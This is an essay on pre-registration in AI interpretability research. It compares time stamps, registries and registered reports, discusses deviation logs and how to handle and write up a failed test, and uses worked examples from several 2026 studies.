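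She can also draft two abstracts before the run, one for a pass and one for a failure. If she has already written "the probe did not reach 80 percent accuracy on new topics," she will find it harder to describe 148 correct answers out of 200 as encouraging. If she has nothing worth writing in the failure abstract, she would probably learn little from a failure and may want to redesign the test.

### What each kind of record proves

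| Record | What it shows | How a researcher could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Private file | She has a plan and says when she wrote it | Edit the file's date |
| Git commit | The order of changes in a project's history | Set a false date, or rewrite the history before anyone copies it |
| Public time stamp of a hash | The file existed by a certain time | Stamp several plans and reveal only the one that passes |
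| Public registry | The plan existed by a certain time, and others can find it | Run the test first, or register a vague plan |
| Custody by a third party | She did not have the test answers when she handed over her method | Collude, or submit repeatedly until something passes |
| Registered report | Reviewers accepted the plan before they saw results | Run the test before submitting, or withdraw after a bad result |

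Most researchers track versions of their code with Git. Each commit, or saved version, has an identifier that depends on all the earlier commits, so anyone with an older copy of the project would notice if the history were rewritten. But the date on a commit comes from the researcher's own computer, and she can set it to anything. If the project is private, nobody else has an older copy that would reveal a rewritten history.

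Many of the pre-registered AI studies of 2026 rely on private records of this kind, and several acknowledge the weakness. *Layered Mutability* (2026) committed its decision rule to a private project two days before the run and calls its pre-registration "self-asserted". *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) put its 16 planning documents online afterwards, and says that a later deposit cannot prove when they were written. Its session logs show the first relevant query to a model nine minutes after the first plan, but those logs also come from the researchers' own computer. *LuthorSQL* (2026), on a model that writes database queries, lists the commit times of its plans and first results, some of which are only three minutes apart. For one run, the plan and the result were committed together, so the project's history can't show which came first.

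With a public time stamp, readers don't have to trust the researcher's clock. OpenTimestamps, a free service, combines many hashes and anchors them in a block of the Bitcoin ledger, which the researcher cannot backdate. The block proves only that a file existed by the time of the block, so she has to wait for it before she starts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used the service for every step of its study, but in three steps the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. For those steps, readers again have only the study's own logs as evidence that the file came before the results.

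A hash doesn't show what the plan says, so a researcher could timestamp ten plans with different analyses, run them all and publish only the one that passed. A registry makes this harder if its entries become public. The Open Science Framework (OSF) registry lets researchers keep a plan under embargo but publishes it when the embargo ends. Plans on AsPredicted, another registry, can stay private indefinitely.

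*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) used an embargo well. It registered hashes with OSF at four milestones and made the registrations public when the paper appeared, so readers can check the released plan against the first one. Only private records document the changes between milestones. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) has five public registrations and logged every access to the real outcome data. One registration records a study that stopped before its run, which an ordinary paper might never have mentioned. Similarly, readers know that *Explanation Multiplicity* still has a repeat on a second model to run only because the plan for it is registered.

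Even a perfect time stamp shows only that the plan existed by a certain time, not that the result didn't exist yet. Having someone else hold the test data comes closer to showing this. Organisers of machine-learning competitions often release the training data but keep the test answers and score each team's submissions themselves. An interpretability researcher could do the same on a small scale by asking a colleague to write 200 new statements and keep them until she has sent him the frozen probe.

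In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researcher follows the plan. This protects the verdict from publication bias and from later changes to the analysis, but it takes much longer than a time stamp because the journal has to find reviewers and get their reviews.

### Recording changes to the plan

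Plans usually change during a project. A useful deviation log records what the researcher knew when she made each change, because a change made before anyone has seen data cannot have been chosen to fit the results.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies software package names that language models invent and checks whether anyone has since registered them. Its log has 20 entries. The researchers wrote 13 before the first live check and six after the checks began but before seeing any result for a whole group. The last entry records a safety check made after the analysis. A reader can skim the first 13 and concentrate on the other seven, although the dates come from a local project.

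Some changes fall in between. *When the harness decides success* (2026) reports that it settled how to calculate the result for one hypothesis before computing any number for it, but after the outcomes of several runs were known. It also dropped another hypothesis because the model behaviour that the test required appeared in 0 of 20 calls in one registered check and 6 of 20 in a second, below the minimum of 10. The paper reports that hypothesis as untestable in its setting rather than as a failed prediction.

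Registering a new test before running it does not always make it confirmatory. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, registered some late additions before running them but after seeing earlier results on the same items. It does not call them confirmatory, which is right because the researchers could have guessed how those items would behave.

Dropping a hypothesis before the run is less worrying, but readers still need to know about it. After an early trial, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) removed one model configuration and the hypothesis attached to it, and recorded the removal in its change log. Without that entry, readers could not tell from the final plan that a hypothesis had been dropped.

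### Earlier attempts in machine learning

The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted pre-registration workshops in 2020 and 2021. They used the registered-report model, in which reviewers accept a paper before its authors run the experiments. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) judged that declaring the important parts of a prediction study in advance was still not common practice.

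They proposed a lighter, two-part form that needs no reviewers. The researcher completes the first part before training any model, recording the research question, the outcome to predict, the input variables, the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. She completes the second part after choosing a model but before testing it, recording how she trained the model, whether she has ever accessed the test data, which further analyses she plans and what has changed since the first part.

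The division suits interpretability because researchers can search for a layer or circuit between the two parts. Before searching, the researcher in the running example would record what she means by truth and how she will score it. After choosing layer 17, she would record the frozen probe. She can still explore freely, but she can't redefine the question to fit what she finds.

Hofman and colleagues show how much the definition matters. An earlier study tried to predict how often people would share a social-media post. Predictions of whether a post would reach ten shares were nearly 100 percent accurate, because very few posts do. Predictions of the number of shares explained only about 35 percent of the variance. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and omit the second.

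They then watched six PhD students use the form in 90-minute sessions. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Beforehand, the students received a copy of the data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could inspect each variable without learning which ones were related.

Several students had to be reminded to commit to specific choices. One planned to fill gaps in the data with the average and later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the original plan because of the form. All but one saw benefits. The form was designed to prevent students from reusing the test data or continuing to update the registration. But when asked, just after completing it, what they would do if the test accuracy was disappointing, three of the six described steps that reused the test data, and two thought they should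 be able to keep updating the registration.

A study of six students from one department, with no comparison group, cannot show that the form makes results more reliable. Its interviews are better evidence that a form alone doesn't teach people why they should use a test set only once. One student pointed out that a motivated researcher could register a plan and depart from it without anyone noticing.

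### Plans and software in two 2026 projects

In the preprint *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether separately trained models come to represent the world in similar ways. (This is a different Shi from the one who led the 2024 circuit tests.) To rely less on memory and good intentions, they kept an event log with the time of every freeze.

Before analysing real data, they ran six known-answer checks, in which the analysis code had to recover an answer they had built into artificial data. The code passed four. In one of the failures, a fitted curve explained 99.78 percent of the variance when the plan required 99.9. They amended the check to score the curve on the same data used to fit it, and it passed. This weakens the check, since a flexible curve will usually match the data it was fitted to more closely than new data. The other failure had a larger effect,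 because none of the replacement methods passed a preliminary check. They therefore did not run the main test of that prediction and reported the method as unvalidated.

Before downloading any weights from the Pythia family of language models, they also wrote the conclusion they would report for each possible outcome of one test. They predicted that a trend linking model size to similarity would weaken by at least 0.10 after a correction for chance. It weakened by 0.034, so they reported the prediction as "not confirmed" and did not run three further tests that depended on it. They admit that they later chose which numbers to include and in what order, so the text was not entirely fixed.

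The paper lists 12 groups of deviations and seven errors in the design of one plan. Some are trivial. For example, the results from two versions of the code differed by less than one part in a trillion, which technically failed a registered check, and the team accepted the result after seeing the verdict. A more serious error was a prediction that went beyond the theorem it was meant to test. Another deviation involved the timing check in one experiment. The program should have confirmed that the predictions came before the scores, but it inspected an unused folder, so the evidence for that order is file creation times.

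In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) tested whether ideas from solid-state physics could help shrink language models, and found a similar gap between the rules and the software. The paper is a single-author preprint, and an AI agent ran the experiments. The rules required each prediction to be committed to git before pilot data was collected. An idea passed only if its main effect exceeded the noise by three standard deviations across at least three random seeds. Ideas that failed went into an append-only catalogue with a note on the lesson learned.

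The catalogue has 18 concluded studies, of which 17 were negative. Listing all of them is valuable because a reader who saw only the one success would not know how many attempts it took.

A program was meant to block any paper whose plan was missing or too late, but Lu found no evidence that anyone had ever switched it on. It would have helped little anyway, because the part that looked for numerical claims found none in Lu's manuscript and misread the "K" in "50K tokens" as kelvin. A second tool compares new ideas with the catalogue and reports overlaps, but it cannot stop a duplicate study. It searches only work that someone has entered, so it missed a preprint that had reached one of Lu's conclusions ten days earlier.

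In both projects, software meant to enforce the plan could fail without anyone noticing. A simple safeguard is a positive control, such as submitting a plan dated after the result and checking that the software rejects it.

The time stamps also did not prevent ordinary mistakes. One of Lu's experiments measured how attention weakens with distance between words, but on average 84 percent of the positions it analysed were filler. Removing the filler reduced one correlation from 0.523, above its registered threshold of 0.40, to 0.047. The planned statistical test was also poor. It gave a t-value of 177.6 for that correlation, while a more cautious comparison between layers gave 2.66 standard errors, below Lu's threshold of three. The main prediction failed with or without the filler. Lu expected simple exponential decay to fit best in 65 to 85 percent of attention heads, but it did so in about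 0.5 percent.

### Evidence from psychology

The best-known evidence that locking a plan changes published results comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 standard papers with 71 registered reports and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the standard papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

The 96 percent is hard to believe at face value. If a share t of the tested hypotheses is true and studies have power w, the expected share of positive results at a 5 percent error level is

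tw + 0.05(1 − t)

Even if every hypothesis were true, getting positive results 96 percent of the time would require 96 percent power, and psychology studies have typically had much less. Selective publication, flexible analysis or both must have raised the figure. Neither is needed to explain the 44 percent rate, which would result from 90 percent power if about 46 percent of the hypotheses were true.

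But the 52-point gap does not measure the effect of pre-registration, because researchers chose their own format, and those who doubted a hypothesis may have been more likely to choose a registered report. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which often test findings that people already question, whereas standard papers were rarely replications. This difference explains only a small part of the gap, because only about half of the registered reports that tested original hypotheses had positive results.

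A registered report also combines a fixed plan with early peer review and a promise to publish, and the comparison can't separate their effects. In *Preregistration in practice*, Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary pre-registration, which has no such promise. They compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the pre-registered ones. The pre-registered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis. This comparison wasn't randomised either, but it suggests that much of the gap in registered reports may come from publishing negative results.

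A prominent paper that seemed to support pre-registration has been retracted. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories using large samples, pre-registration and open methods had replicated 86 percent of their new findings. They credited these practices for the high rate, although they had no comparison group that did not use them. Critics checked the paper against its public records and found that the authors had not pre-registered the analyses behind the central claim, despite saying that they had. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, also citing outcome measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that their statement about pre-registration was wrong but disputed the other concerns.

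The retraction removes one piece of evidence for pre-registration but is not evidence against it. It also shows how records of plans are supposed to work. Peer reviewers at a leading journal missed a false statement about a plan, and outsiders could expose it only because they could compare it with the real plans.

### Objections

Pre-registration is easier to fake in computing than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and leaves records in many hospitals, but a researcher can run a probe on 200 statements in a minute, see that it passes, and then register the plan. Even *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, which used signed receipts from a time-stamp authority and anchors in Bitcoin, acknowledges that these cannot rule out undisclosed runs outside its own software.

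An alternative to custody is to choose the test examples at random after the plan is public. The plan could specify that a random seed from the first Bitcoin block after the time stamp will select 200 of the 5,000 listed statements. Suppose the researcher has secretly run the probe on the whole list and knows that its accuracy is 78 percent. She still cannot know which statements will be selected, and a probe with that accuracy has only about a 1 percent chance of meeting her criterion of at least 170 correct answers out of 200. This method fails if she registers many plans and reports only one, and it doesn't stop her from choosing a list that suits the probe.

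Much of the best interpretability work is exploratory and does not need registration, since researchers cannot plan for structures they have not yet imagined. One student in the interviews feared that the form would have prevented an earlier analysis that had produced insights into transformers, then realised that the form would not have applied because the analysis was exploratory. Others object to pre-registration because they see interpretability as mostly exploratory. Their objection has more force against rules that would require pre-registration for every paper. Such rules would give researchers an incentive to describe exploration as a test, and reviewers might treat a time stamp as a sign of quality. Hofman and colleagues also warn against treating registration as a sign of quality, since a registered study can still use a bad metric or unrepresentative data.

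The strongest alternative is replication on new data. If another team writes 200 new statements and the frozen probe passes again, it hardly matters when the first researcher wrote her plan. New data would also expose some errors that a time stamp can't, such as a test set that happened to suit the probe. Hofman and colleagues expect pre-registration to help most where new data are hard to get, but interpretability researchers can often produce more in an afternoon.

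For a probe or a small circuit, an hour spent on new test examples is probably more useful than an hour spent on stronger proof of when the plan was fixed. But a team repeating the test is as free as the first team to choose a metric, drop awkward examples or leave a failure unpublished, so it also needs a fixed criterion. A basic time stamp takes only a few minutes, so it doesn't take resources away from replication. When a test takes too many resources to repeat, as with a circuit search in a very large model, the record of the original plan may be the only protection readers have.

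## What groups do after a criterion fails

If the truth probe labels 148 of 200 statements correctly, the registered verdict is "failed". The researcher's options then depend on why the probe failed.

### Four reasons for not passing

| What happened | Example with the truth probe | What she can conclude | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim failed | 148 of 200 correct | The probe's accuracy on this population is below 80 percent | Form a new claim and test it on new statements |
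| The sample was too small | 16 of 20 correct | The accuracy could be on either side of 80 percent | Plan a larger test |
| The test was invalid | Her code does not reproduce the probe's old scores | Nothing about the claim | Repair the code and test on statements whose results she has not seen |
| The plan contained an error | The answer key marks some true statements as false | Only how well the probe matches a faulty key | Report the registered verdict and the error, then write a new plan |

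A researcher has to check whether the test was valid before looking at the score, because a broken run can produce numbers that look like a failed claim. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* pre-registered this order. One of its validity checks failed because the researchers had to repeat three runs after a timeout. They reported the failed check even though all 320 samples were valid.

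Few researchers look for flaws in a test they have just passed. Suppose a researcher looks only after a failure, always finds a flaw, and reruns the test on new statements. A probe with a true accuracy of exactly 80 percent would then pass about 8 percent of the time instead of 4. The plan should therefore list the conditions that make a test invalid, and she has to apply them to good results too. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) permanently withdrew the confirmatory status of one experiment, which had produced an attractive result and a p-value, because it had run while a halt was in force. The experiment was rebuilt on an independent population and gave a positive result, but this was not used to reinstate the old one.

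A positive control can also show that the criterion itself is at fault. In *What Survives Control Calibration?*, Uyar locked a rule for accepting an explanation of how a network does a task. The explanation had to be among the most compact found and beat matched controls, such as untrained networks. Uyar tested 120 candidate explanations in each of three settings, and none passed.

In one setting, however, Uyar had built the network and knew the true explanation. That explanation also failed, because it only tied with the controls. In all three settings, the only candidate compact enough to qualify had too few controls at its level of complexity, so nothing could have passed. Uyar notes that in the two trained networks, the best candidates with enough controls did worse than those controls. This is some evidence against them, but because the rule also rejected an explanation known to be true,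 it cannot show that they are false. Uyar would have found the problem before the search by trying the rule on the known explanation first.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A failed test does not show that an effect is absent. Suppose the researcher trains another probe at layer 3, and it gets 104 of 200 statements right. Guessing would do at least that well 31 percent of the time. But the 95 percent upper bound on the probe's accuracy is 58 percent, so the probe may well be slightly better than guessing, and she can't conclude that layer 3 holds no information about truth. If the probe had got 10 of 20 right, the upper bound would be about 70 percent.

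As in the earlier comparison of two methods, the researcher must choose an equivalence margin before the test if she wants to claim that an effect is absent. The margin is the range of effects she considers too small to matter. If she planned to treat any accuracy below 60 percent as too low to matter, 104 correct answers are enough to conclude that the probe has no useful accuracy. With a limit of 55 percent, the same score would be inconclusive. Even if the probe were only guessing, she would need about 600 statements to have an 80 percent chance of showing that its accuracy is below 55 percent.

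For a difference that could go in either direction, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a procedure with two one-sided tests. If d is the observed difference, s its standard error and Δ the margin, the researcher computes

t₁ = (d + Δ)/s and t₂ = (d − Δ)/s

A group can claim equivalence if t₁ is significantly above zero and t₂ is significantly below it. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie between −Δ and Δ.

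In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online textbook, researchers ask people to carry heavy boxes and want to show that this tires them without changing their mood. With 15 people in each group, average mood is 4.55 in one and 4.87 in the other, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.42). They decide that a difference of less than half a point would not matter. The 90 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35, which extends below −0.5, so they cannot claim that mood stayed the same.

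With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. It now lies just within the margin. It also excludes zero, so the boxes did affect mood, but by too little to matter.

In interpretability, an equivalence result applies only to the method that produced it. Even if a linear probe at layer 3 does no better than guessing, the network may still store the information there in a form the probe cannot read.

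### The path not taken in *Before the Choice*

Sion ran into most of these problems in a single project, reported in the preprint *Before the Choice* (November 2026). The project investigated whether a language model internally represents the option it is about to reject.

The model, Gemma 4 31B, read the description of a small graph and answered A or B. Each answer led down its own branch to a reward. A probe took the activations just before the answer and predicted which of six candidates was the second state on the branch the model did not choose. The graphs came in pairs, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right on both. Guessing would succeed on 1/36 of pairs, or 0.028.

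Sion found two problems before the main test. The original target was the final state of the unchosen branch, but in all 300 pilot graphs that state had the smallest reward in the prompt, so a program could have found it by comparing numbers. The first model, Qwen3-4B, chose the better branch in only 9 of 16 trials (56 percent), and the plan required 70 percent, so Sion did not probe that model.

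To pass, the probe had to beat four baselines, with a 95 percent lower bound above zero for each difference. The verdict would be "insufficient" if fewer than 180 pairs were usable or they came from fewer than 100 families of related graphs. The probe had scored only 0.030 on the development data, so it was likely to fail, but Sion ran the sealed test without changing anything.

The probe got 6 of 293 pairs right, or 0.020. One baseline, which used seven features of the text and the model's answer but no activations, scored 0.195. Sion recorded the verdict as "not met" and did not use the sealed data again.

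An exploratory follow-up on the development data showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. The plan included a check that the model could do the task, but no positive control to check that the probe could read a simple label. With that control, the verdict would probably have been "invalid test". The verdict of "not met" is still correct under the registered rule, but it is weak evidence about the model.

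Sion then improved the probe by giving it the activations from when the model read each candidate's label, and paired accuracy rose to about 0.69. However, a high score on this target could not show that the model represents the unchosen path, because only two states lay at the relevant depth, one on each branch. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one scored 0.818. Sion had already written and hashed a plan to confirm the improved probe, but dropped it before generating any test data.

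The redesigned task removed this shortcut. The unchosen branch now split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, which swapped roles between the two graphs in each pair. In the main condition, the model's choice, the candidate labels and the activations for the two continuations were identical in both graphs. A decoder that relied only on these would give the same answer for both graphs and be right exactly half the time.

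The first scoring rule for this task required both answers in a pair to be right and wrongly assumed that this would happen by chance 25 percent of the time. The correct answer differed between the two graphs, so a probe that always gave two different answers, but guessed their order, would get both right half the time. In a simulation, such a probe produced a false positive every time. Sion switched to accuracy on single graphs, compared with 0.50, and used a significance test that allowed for the links within families. In simulations, the new rule had a false-positive rate of 2.2 to 2.5 percent, against a target of 2.5 percent. Sion made this change before recording any activations for the new task, so the result could not have influenced it.

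The first run gave an accuracy of 0.479, but the probe scored only 0.399 on a positive control for which the plan required 0.80, so Sion classed the run as inconclusive. Sion then added 3,000 graphs and chose a new layer based on the positive control alone. On families not used for training or for choosing the layer, the probe scored 0.886 on the positive control, 0.756 on identifying the continuation of the chosen branch, and 0.521 (p = 0.18) on the unchosen branch.

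Sion labels this result exploratory, although the data were new. The registered criteria for the run covered only whether the probe was sensitive enough, and no sealed test followed. Sion decided against one after estimating that, with about 600 families, it would have only 35 percent power to detect a two-point advantage.

The score of 0.521 also does not show that the model ignores the unchosen branch. Its 95 percent interval, 0.480 to 0.557, would fit within a margin of ten points either side of 0.50 but not within a margin of five, and Sion had not set a margin. When the prompt gave the crucial rules earlier, the probe scored 0.703 on the unchosen branch, though the activations for the candidates may have contributed to that score.

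### A correlation with the wrong sign

In *Before the Choice*, the failed test led to a better experiment but not to a positive finding. In *HiPACE*, a September preprint, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did get a positive finding after their registered test failed, so it matters more how they got from the failed test to that finding.

They studied a habit of sparse autoencoders called absorption, in which a shared direction for "fruit" replaces separate features for apple, banana and pear. Suppose k members of a family are active at once, each active feature costs λ, and each member differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Separate features cost λk and reconstruct the activations perfectly. A single shared feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when

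λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

Zhang and colleagues preregistered the prediction that families of nouns for which the right-hand side is larger would show less absorption, and tested it on 50 families in the small model Pythia-160M. They would count a correlation of −0.6 or lower as a pass, anything above −0.3 as falsification, and a value in between as partial support. The observed correlation was +0.41, with a 95 percent interval of 0.13 to 0.62.

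They published the result as a falsification, together with the plan and its four dated amendments. One amendment had replaced the original model, Gemma 2 2B, because using it required accepting a licence. Another added a replication that included the larger Pythia-410M, with a commitment to publish the result either way. The correlation in the larger model was +0.49, so the prediction failed again.

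Zhang and colleagues trace the positive correlation to an error in the plan. They had measured absorption by the share of a family's members that have the same most active feature. Even if every member has its own feature, that share is about 25 percent in a family of four and about 10 percent in a family of ten. They had also used family size in place of k in the formula, and k/(k − 1) falls from 1.33 to 1.11 as k rises from four to ten. Small families therefore tend to score high on both measures, which pushes the correlation up whether or not the theory is right.

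This is a convincing account of why the test was flawed, but the theory still lacks support. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the effect of family size from the absorption scores, the correlations were close to zero rather than negative. A prediction about autoencoders of different widths also failed, and family size cannot explain that failure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their checks only partly show whether the metric or the theory was at fault. Their account of the replication is also confusing. They write that controlling for family size changed the correlations by at most 0.05 and also that it eliminated the signal, but a change of 0.05 cannot eliminate a correlation of 0.49.

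They then developed a new measure, which compares the autoencoder's directions with a family's shared direction and with its members' individual directions. They chose the measure's details using one set of families, froze them, and tested it on other families. The correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and none of 500 random regroupings of the family members produced a correlation as strong at either layer.

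Freezing a revised measure and testing it on new families is the right procedure, and the result is reasonable evidence for a narrower claim about this model. But the new families came from the same model and set of autoencoders, and each layer used its own version of the measure. The failed correlation appears in the limitations section and an appendix, but the paper's abstract gives only the two successful ones, so someone who read only the abstract would think the theory had passed every test.

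### Revision or rescue

Researchers are supposed to change their minds when a prediction fails, so weakening a hypothesis is not suspicious in itself. It becomes an attempt to rescue the hypothesis when the weaker version only accommodates the failed result and makes no new prediction that could also fail.

A study of small transformers, posted on a forum in June 2026, shows that revising a criterion is both valuable and difficult. An independent researcher proposed the "N-criterion", under which a network keeps information in its activations if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The researcher committed two sets of predictions to a public git repository before training the relevant models.

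One model learned to solve mazes. Predicting the next step requires the current position and the goal but not the starting cell, so a probe should not have been able to read the starting cell from the network's activations. The plan's criterion was that a probe on the trained network would beat one on an untrained network by at most 10 points, but the margin was 15.

The author then proposed a weaker hypothesis, that networks mostly keep the information they need but also carry forward information that appears directly in the input. This led to two predictions about a model trained on web-server logs. The size of the first request in a session should be readable because it is in the input, while the running count of large responses should not be, because the network would have to compute it without needing it. The first prediction held, with an advantage of 17 points over the untrained network.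 The second failed because the running count had an advantage of 29 points, or 22 after a correction for position in the session.

The first revision was legitimate because new data could have refuted it, and half of it did fail. The author now defends only the claim that networks carry input information forward, and gives it about a 40 percent chance of surviving the next serious test. The post lists two successes for this claim, but one is the maze result that inspired it, so only the web-server result was a real test. The author also wonders whether the claim merely restates what was already known about how transformers copy information, in which case it may be true but add little.

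The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a similar distinction for whole research programmes. He asked whether a changed theory predicts anything new, and whether any of those predictions come true.

Even legitimate revisions increase the overall chance of a false pass, because each new version could pass by luck. A report on the version that passes should therefore list the earlier ones.

A failed hypothesis is harder to rescue when the plan already states what happens next. *Not One Belief* (2026), which compares a model's stated confidence with what a probe can read from its activations, registered two hypotheses and a stopping rule. One hypothesis was that stated confidence would rise after a misleading argument, but it fell by 0.17. The other was that the probe would predict correct answers better than stated confidence does, but its advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero.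 The plan had already specified that if both hypotheses failed, the project would continue without one. The researchers label everything else in the paper exploratory, except for two studies they registered later.

Before each paid experiment in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote down what they would do after a null or adverse result. A ledger links each rule to the verdict that followed. Two of the rules took effect, one stopping a line of work and the other blocking a launch, and the researchers admit they would have preferred otherwise.

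### Negative results at Goodfire and Google DeepMind

Most of these examples come from individuals or small academic teams. Established interpretability groups also publish failures, though not always from registered tests.

Mayner reported the failure of a registered primary method in the title of an undated report on a Goodfire site, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. The work concerns parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into many small parts and then groups the parts into mechanisms. Mayner predicted that the primary method, Fisher cosine, which groups parts by their effect on the output, would recover known mechanisms better than coactivation, which groups parts that matter on the same inputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, coactivation averaged 0.99 over 20 small networks and Fisher cosine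 averaged −0.01.

Mayner also reports a favorable result for Fisher but treats it as a diagnostic rather than a win. On 27 artificial decompositions, Fisher scored 0.36 and coactivation scored about zero. The plan counted a comparison only if the coactivation baseline could tell related parts from unrelated ones with an AUC of at least 0.60, and here its AUC was only 0.47.

The plan also contained an error. Its final test, on a language model with 67 million parameters, required different documents for fitting and testing, but the data had no document labels, so nobody could check that the two sets were separate. Mayner reports no verdict on that question. Before computing any test score, Mayner committed a separate protocol to test a different question on the same model, using a split the data allowed. Coactivation again did best, this time against two other methods.

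Google DeepMind did not present its best-known negative results as pre-registered. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on autoencoder features and ordinary linear probes on the raw activations, then tested both on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. The ordinary probes did better. The team decided to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing failures elsewhere as well as this result, which they considered insufficient on its own.

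Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues recall that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline (*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about their peer-reviewed 2025 paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*). But when researchers try many baselines, the best one will sometimes beat a good method by chance, so a negative finding of this kind benefits from fresh data as much as a positive one does.

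The DeepMind result led to a dispute about what the experiment had tested. Sam Marks, whose team had used autoencoders in its auditing game, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that work better on new kinds of data. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier does better when it relies on a few understandable concepts, and a failure should lower expectations of interpretability in general. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap still counts against autoencoders.

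Both positions are reasonable, and the data don't show which is right. A registered plan might have helped, because the team would have had to write down the claim and what a failure would mean before knowing the result. Marks could then have objected to the plan while the team could still change the experiment.

A replication can use the original study's criterion, which gives some of the protection of a registered plan. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in 2026 that two Claude models could sometimes detect a concept he inserted into their activations. A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the insertion, named the concept, did so immediately and stayed coherent. At the best settings, the models met all four conditions about 20 percent of the time. An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 trials and no false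 alarms in 80 controls.

The replicator kept the requirement that responses be coherent, although dropping it would have produced successes. With strong insertions, Llama's output often named the concept but was otherwise nonsense, and with weak ones it was coherent but did not mention the concept.

Across the settings tested, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 0.7 percent, or 14 percent for any single setting with 20 trials. But the trials used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model. The replicator also couldn't check the whole procedure on a model known to meet the strict criterion, because there was none. The replicator acknowledges the first two limits. The failed replication also led the replicator to suggest, with little confidence, that Anthropic's training may explain the difference, but it did not test this explanation.

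Of these projects, only Mayner's report describes a pre-registered test. It is unclear whether any interpretability laboratory has a published policy on when its teams must register a test or publish a failure. The DeepMind team wrote that their results were not a good fit for a paper but might benefit the community, which suggests that publishing them was the team's own choice. If publication is optional, outsiders cannot tell how many other failures a laboratory has not published.

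### Writing up a failure

The researcher whose probe failed the registered criterion should say so in her abstract, before any other result. She could write, "The probe labelled 148 of 200 statements correctly and failed the registered criterion, which required 170." If she opens with a later success, as the *HiPACE* abstract does, many readers will never find out that the registered test failed.

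She can then describe what she found afterwards, under a heading that marks it as exploratory. In the earlier example, the probe labelled 91 of 100 plain statements correctly but only 57 of 100 negated ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so readers should not dismiss it just because it is labelled exploratory.

She also has to leave the threshold at 80 percent. She may have good reasons to think it was too strict, but a reason that occurs to her only after a failure is hard for others to trust. She can ask whether she would have made the same change if the probe had passed. Sion's correction to the chance level meets this standard because Sion fixed an arithmetic error before there was any result to protect. If the threshold was a mistake, she can explain why next to the registered verdict and use a better one in her next plan.

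She now claims that the probe recognises truth in plain statements. To test this, she needs a new plan and new statements, because the old 100 plain statements cannot count towards the verdict. The 82-statement test worked out earlier would be large enough if the probe's true accuracy on plain statements is 90 percent. She should mention the first test when she reports the second, because its failure led her to narrow the claim.

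New data are not always available. A researcher may be studying a model that its developer has withdrawn, or a behaviour with only a few dozen examples. She can still publish the revised claim, but it stays exploratory until someone finds a way to test it.
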